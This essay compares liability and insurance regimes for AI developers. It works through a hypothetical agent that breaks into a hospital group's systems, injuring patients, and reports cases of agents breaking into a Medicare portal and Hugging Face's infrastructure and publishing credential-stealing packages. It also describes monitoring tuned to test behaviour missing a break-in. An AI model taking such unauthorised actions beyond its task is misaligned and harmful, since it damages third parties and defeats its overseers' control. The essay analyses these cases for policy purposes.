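Other objections concern the comparison with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also favours nuclear power as a model, acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Engineers know how a reactor can melt down, and a reactor runs for decades with few major changes. The nuclear pool spreads an accident's cost over 95 reactors. If the six companies in the White House accord had to provide the same $15.8 billion between them, each would owe about $2.6 billion. Their models might share a flaw, in which case several companies could face claims at once.

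Trout's strongest evidence in favour is insurers' record of estimating probabilities. A 1975 government-commissioned report put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming about 1 in 400, and a 1992 review of incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to the government's experts, because Three Mile Island happened between the two estimates. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious, though that caution is useful when nobody can measure the risk.

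### Insurance, pools, posted capital and the state

A law requiring insurance could easily achieve little. Trout describes a weak version that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurance companies they own. The money would stay within the group, and no outsider would examine the risk.

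Trout's preferred version would apply to only a few frontier developers, require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and ban developers from using insurers they own. If the annual premium were 10% of the maximum payout, OpenAI would pay $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of its recent revenue. But insurers might refuse to sell policies larger than about $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly.

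A mutual would let developers' own engineers examine one another's safety cases. The nuclear industry has something similar in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But AI developers guard their secrets more closely than utilities do, and established members might use a mutual's rules to keep out new competitors. Members should pay in advance, because the prospect of paying after an accident did not lead nuclear operators to police one another before 1979.

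A government could instead require each developer to set aside capital to compensate its victims. Nobody else would then have to estimate the probability of an accident, which helps when nobody can check a step in the safety case. But setting aside $20 billion would cost $1 billion a year if investors wanted an extra 5% return on it, and few start-ups could afford that. Trout doubts that such a rule would change how the heads of OpenAI or xAI behave, though this is a guess. Boomhower's study suggests that the rule would matter most for small companies. It also wouldn't bring in an inspector, so it would do nothing to correct a developer that sincerely underestimates the risk.

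| Arrangement | Who has to estimate the risk | Where the money comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Premiums and insurers' capital | Insurers may not offer enough cover |
| Industry pool | The developers together | All members | Few members, who may share the same flaw |
| Posted capital | Each developer for itself | The developer responsible | Expensive, with no outside check |
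| State backstop | The government, if it charges for the risk | Taxpayers, or fees | A subsidy if the fee is too low |

Only a government could cover most of a $200 billion loss. After September 11, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. Britain's scheme, Pool Re, began in 1993, after an IRA bomb in London led insurers to withdraw cover. Insurers pay premiums into the pool, which pays the Treasury for its guarantee.

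Trout would have the government charge AI developers according to their risk, which raises the same estimation problem as a charge on release. If the government charged nothing, taxpayers would bear the cost of the steps nobody could check, and the developer would keep the profits.

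## How would each approach handle the same accident?

Suppose a company that sells bandages and gloves to hospitals asks the office agent to sort out unpaid invoices. The agent cannot see whether one hospital group has paid, so it breaks into the group's systems to find out, and damages them. The hospitals work on paper for three weeks. They lose $250 million of income and spend $90 million on repairs. Forty patients are seriously injured because their treatment is delayed, and their losses come to $60 million. The losses total $400 million.

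The developer had assumed that the agent's behaviour in tests would predict its behaviour in use. That assumption was false, but no test available at release would have shown this. The monitoring missed the break-in because the developer had tuned it to the agent's behaviour in tests. The logs show that the agent caused the damage.

The developer could have prevented the accident by keeping the agent off every network except the customer's own, but this would have made the agent less useful, at a cost of $40 million.

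### Negligence

The hospital group has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. It cannot name a better test, so it names the network restriction.

The five experts put the chance of a severe accident at between one in a million and one in 100. If the jury weights their estimates equally, the chance is about 0.22%, and preventing a $400 million loss was worth about $0.9 million. The group's lawyers would reply that the developer should also have considered much worse accidents. But even if the possible loss was $10 billion, the restriction was worth only about $22 million, still less than it cost. If the jury gives the most worried expert 40% of the weight, that value rises to about $42 million, enough to justify the cost.

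The hospital group would therefore probably lose. The group and the patients would then bear the $400 million, apart from whatever their own insurers paid. Even if the group won, it might recover little of its lost income, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. The patients would have a better claim because they were physically hurt.

Under this rule the developer has little reason to do anything differently beforehand, except perhaps to write down fewer of its doubts.

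### A premise challenge with the burden shifted

If the hospital group only has to show that the agent clearly misbehaved and caused the loss, the developer must then prove that it took reasonable care, including when it relied on the false premise.

The same uncertainty now puts the developer at a disadvantage, because it has to persuade the jury that the restriction was not worth $40 million and no expert can establish the probability needed to show that. If the judge excluded both sides' expert testimony as too speculative, the hospital group would win instead of losing. The developer would probably pay the full $400 million if the law that shifted the burden also covered financial loss, and perhaps only the patients' $60 million if it did not.

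The new European directive would help the patients but not the hospital group, because only individuals can claim. The developer would argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence might fail, as it did in the English infected-blood case, because the developer knew of the risk and lacked only a test for it.

Before the accident, the developer would have wanted evidence that it had seriously considered the restriction. It might have adopted the restriction for the first few months, when it knew least.

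A challenge before release could have prevented the accident. A reviewer who questioned the premise would have received no good answer, and anyone with the power to refuse the release could have refused it. But the same objection applies to almost every AI agent, and this one was worth $100 million a month to its users.

### A conditional licence

The sample licence barred hospitals from using the agent but not companies that sell to hospitals, so the accident could still happen. A regulator that wants to protect hospitals has to limit which systems the agent can reach as well as who can buy it.

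The cap of 1,000 customers would have helped more. Suppose the flaw causes one accident like this for every million months of use by a customer. If the developer had released the agent to 100,000 businesses, the chance of at least one such accident in six months would have been about 45%, compared with about 0.6% for 1,000 businesses. But under the cap, six months without an accident would have been almost certain even with the flaw, and the regulator might have raised the cap without learning anything about the flaw.

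After the accident, the licence would be suspended at once, because the agent had taken a harmful action of a kind the testers never planted. The suspension could prevent a second accident while a lawsuit was still in its first week, but it would not compensate the hospital group.

Without a safe harbour, the hospital group could still sue for negligence. The developer's compliance with the licence would count as evidence of care, so the group would probably lose unless the developer had broken a condition. With a full safe harbour, the judge would dismiss the claim before the developer had to hand over documents, so outsiders would learn less about what the developer had known. If the safe harbour protected the developer only on points the regulator had checked, the claim could continue, because the regulator had accepted this premise without checking it.

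Illinois's failed SB 3444 would not have protected the developer here, because the loss was below $1 billion and fewer than 100 people died or were seriously injured.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the hospital group would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss, which the logs show. The developer would pay $400 million under a statute that covered financial loss. If a court instead called frontier AI abnormally dangerous under existing law, the developer would probably owe only the patients' $60 million. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply only if three weeks of paper records counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

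Strict liability would change the developer's behaviour less than the size of the bill suggests. If the chance of an accident like this were 0.22%, the developer would expect to pay about $0.9 million, too little to justify spending $40 million on the restriction. If the developer believed its own estimate of one in a million, it would expect to pay $400. An insurer, or a regulator that charged for the risk in advance, would use its own estimate, so either might influence the developer more than the threat of a judgment. Strict liability would still give the developer a reason to limit its number of customers if it thought each one added enough risk.

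Gabriel Weil would treat this accident as a warning of something worse and add punitive damages. These could be at most $3.6 billion if courts limited them to nine times the compensation.

| Approach | What the hospital group must prove | Who probably bears the loss | What the developer would have done differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer should have restricted the agent, and that would have prevented the loss | The hospital group and patients | Very little |
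| Premise challenge, burden shifted | The agent clearly misbehaved and caused the loss | The developer | Documented its reasons, and perhaps restricted the agent at first |
| Conditional licence, no safe harbour | As for negligence | The hospital group and patients, unless the developer broke a condition | Started with 1,000 customers and reported incidents |
| Conditional licence, full safe harbour | The developer broke a condition, and that caused the loss | The hospital group and patients | The same, with no reason to exceed the conditions |
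| Strict liability covering financial loss | The agent caused the loss | The developer | Bought insurance, and perhaps limited its customers |

### If a cheap test had existed

Suppose a $100,000 test would certainly have revealed the problem. There is an 80% chance that the developer would then have fixed it, and an 80% chance that the fix would have worked. The test would have had a 64% chance of preventing the accident, so the hospital group could prove causation. Even counting only a $400 million loss at a 0.22% chance, the test was worth about $570,000. The developer was careless to skip it, and would probably lose under both negligence and a shifted burden.

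A regulator should have required the test as a condition of the licence. If the regulator had overlooked it, a full safe harbour would protect a developer that had saved $100,000 and caused $400 million of damage, which is the worst result under any of the rules.

Under strict liability, the developer owes the same amount as before, but it now has a good reason to run the test, even if it expects that no court will ever ask about it.

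### If the user had been reckless

Suppose a manager at the supplier had told the agent to get the payment records however it could. Roll Call reported that Senator Josh Hawley used a similar example at his September hearing, saying that if an AI product crashes a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible. But his plan also made users liable for reckless deployment, so the hospital group could pursue the supplier too.

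Victims may not be able to collect all the money they are owed. In many American states, each defendant in a negligence case pays only for its own share of the fault. If damages were $400 million and the jury put 80% of the fault on the supplier and 20% on the developer, the supplier would owe $320 million and the developer $80 million. If the supplier had only $5 million of assets, $315 million would go unpaid. Some states let victims collect the whole sum from either defendant, so the developer there would end up paying about $395 million.

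The manager's instruction also changes which premise failed. The agent should have refused to break into a hospital, and testers can check whether a model refuses such requests. The hospital group might therefore find it easier than in the original case to prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer was less to blame.

A regulator could suspend only the supplier's use of the agent. Under strict liability, the developer would pay and then try to recover the money from the supplier. Ramakrishnan objects to making developers pay for misuse of ordinary tools, but that objection is weaker here because the agent carried out the break-in itself.

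### If the loss had been $400 billion

Carelessness is much easier to prove when the loss is larger. Suppose the same flaw had affected hospitals and their suppliers across the country. If the developer should have foreseen a loss on that scale, the $40 million restriction was worth buying at any probability above 1 in 10,000, and the five experts' estimates average 22 times that.

A developer with $20 billion of assets could pay only five cents on the dollar of a $400 billion judgment, and a $2 billion insurance policy would add half a cent. The liability rule would determine who received that $22 billion. The victims, their insurers or the government would bear the other $378 billion.

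A bill like SB 3444 would now apply, so the victims would have to prove recklessness or intent. But for an accident of this size, limiting the release beforehand matters most. Even the cap of 1,000 customers might not help, since one customer could start an attack that spread.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent did something similar in Australia in June 2026, with far smaller consequences. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one government body. Early on June 19, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance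 system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted data or kept its access. The clearest harm was to the government, which had to investigate and secure its systems.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of old test and training runs. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company was looking for such incidents because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity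 officials learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

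On November 10 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the government also plans binding rules for frontier developers and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It may make it a criminal offence for developers not to take reasonable precautions against their models causing harm.

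That offence could work much like a premise challenge with the burden of proof shifted to the developer. Under Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, the company has to prove that it had adequate procedures. If parliament copied that rule, a developer would have to justify its precautions even when nobody had suffered a measurable loss.

Lawsuits are poorly suited to the Medicare breach. Under either negligence or strict liability, damages would mainly cover the government's costs, and punitive damages tied to that sum would also be small. A licence could have done more, but only if it covered internal agents, because the safeguards OpenAI applied to released models were missing here. The sample licence's 72-hour deadline would also have brought the report forward by several weeks, but the 72 hours would have started only when somebody at OpenAI found the breach.

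### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a larger attack on a private company. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved went on to join the attack, and they compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure without causing physical damage. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, during the incident, also took part.

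OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Hugging Face's systems were compromised after July 9, so the public learned of it in less than two weeks. OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office, though it was unclear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by deaths, injuries, disrupted infrastructure and damage to property, which probably means physical property. The European Commission reads the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind courts.

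In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach there.

California's reporting law has similar gaps. According to LawAI, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage only if it reaches $1 billion. The developer in the example would have to report the hospital accident because patients were hurt, but $400 million of damage alone would not require a report. Since the Hugging Face attack, an executive order has directed California officials to recommend a broader definition.

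Hugging Face would have a stronger negligence claim than the hospital group. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have kept them, and would not have to prove that a premise about released models was false. Hugging Face probably could not recover under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, because the damage was not physical. LawAI sees a plausible criminal case under the federal hacking statute, though intent would be hard to prove. It wants Congress to extend the statute to developers that recklessly cause break-ins through their agents.

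In the Medicare case, the victim learned of the attack from the company responsible and could not have sued under any rule before then. A duty to search for and report incidents would therefore make every form of liability work better.

### What each approach costs

Nobody has measured these costs for AI, but researchers have measured some of them in other fields.

Much of the money spent on lawsuits never reaches the injured. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, estimated in *Tort Costs in America* (2022) that the American tort system cost $443 billion in 2020 and that claimants received 53% of it. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed medical malpractice claims and found that lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for each dollar of compensation.

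Lawsuits can be expensive even when claimants don't have to prove carelessness. Many asbestos claims relied on strict product liability, but *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), by Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, estimated that claimants had kept only 42% of the money spent. The hospital group should spend much less, because the logs establish causation, which asbestos workers could seldom prove.

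Lawsuits also leave many victims unpaid. In Studdert's study, 27% of the claims in which a medical error had caused an injury ended with no payment. Russell Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had even filed a claim. Victims of AI agents could be even less likely to file, since some will not know that an agent was involved.

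The best figures on licensing come from medicines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that the Food and Drug Administration took a median of 322 days to review new drugs. In 2017, Downing and another group looked at 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. About 32% later had a significant new safety problem, but manufacturers withdrew only three. Most of those approvals were therefore not mistakes. The 32% is better read as the share of drugs about which regulators learned something important after approval.

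In the table, "measured" marks a figure from one of these fields, and everything else is a judgement about AI.

| Cost | Negligence | Premise challenge, burden shifted | Conditional licence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and expert expense | Measured: 54 cents per dollar of compensation in malpractice claims | Judgement: less for victims, more for developers | Judgement: about $58 million a year for reviewers, plus any lawsuits | Measured: 58% of asbestos spending did not reach claimants. Judgement: less if logs settle causation |
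| Delay to useful systems | Judgement: little | Judgement: some, as developers gather evidence | Measured: a median of 322 days for new drugs. Judgement: weeks for a single safety measure | Judgement: little, unless developers cannot get insurance |
| Wrongly approved systems | Judgement: many, because the developer decides alone | Judgement: somewhat fewer | Measured: 3 of 222 new drugs withdrawn, and 32% with a later safety problem | Judgement: many if developers are overconfident |
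| Uncompensated victims | Measured: 27% of malpractice claims involving a harmful error, and most victims never claim | Judgement: fewer | Judgement: as for negligence, or nearly all with a full safe harbour | Judgement: fewest, if the developer can pay and the law covers financial loss |
| Information gained | Judgement: a good deal from disclosed documents, but late and often lost in settlements | Judgement: more, because developers must justify their choices | Judgement: most, if the regulator enforces reporting. Measured: more than half of 313 ordered device studies were still under way in 2015 | Judgement: less about the developer's care, more from insurers |
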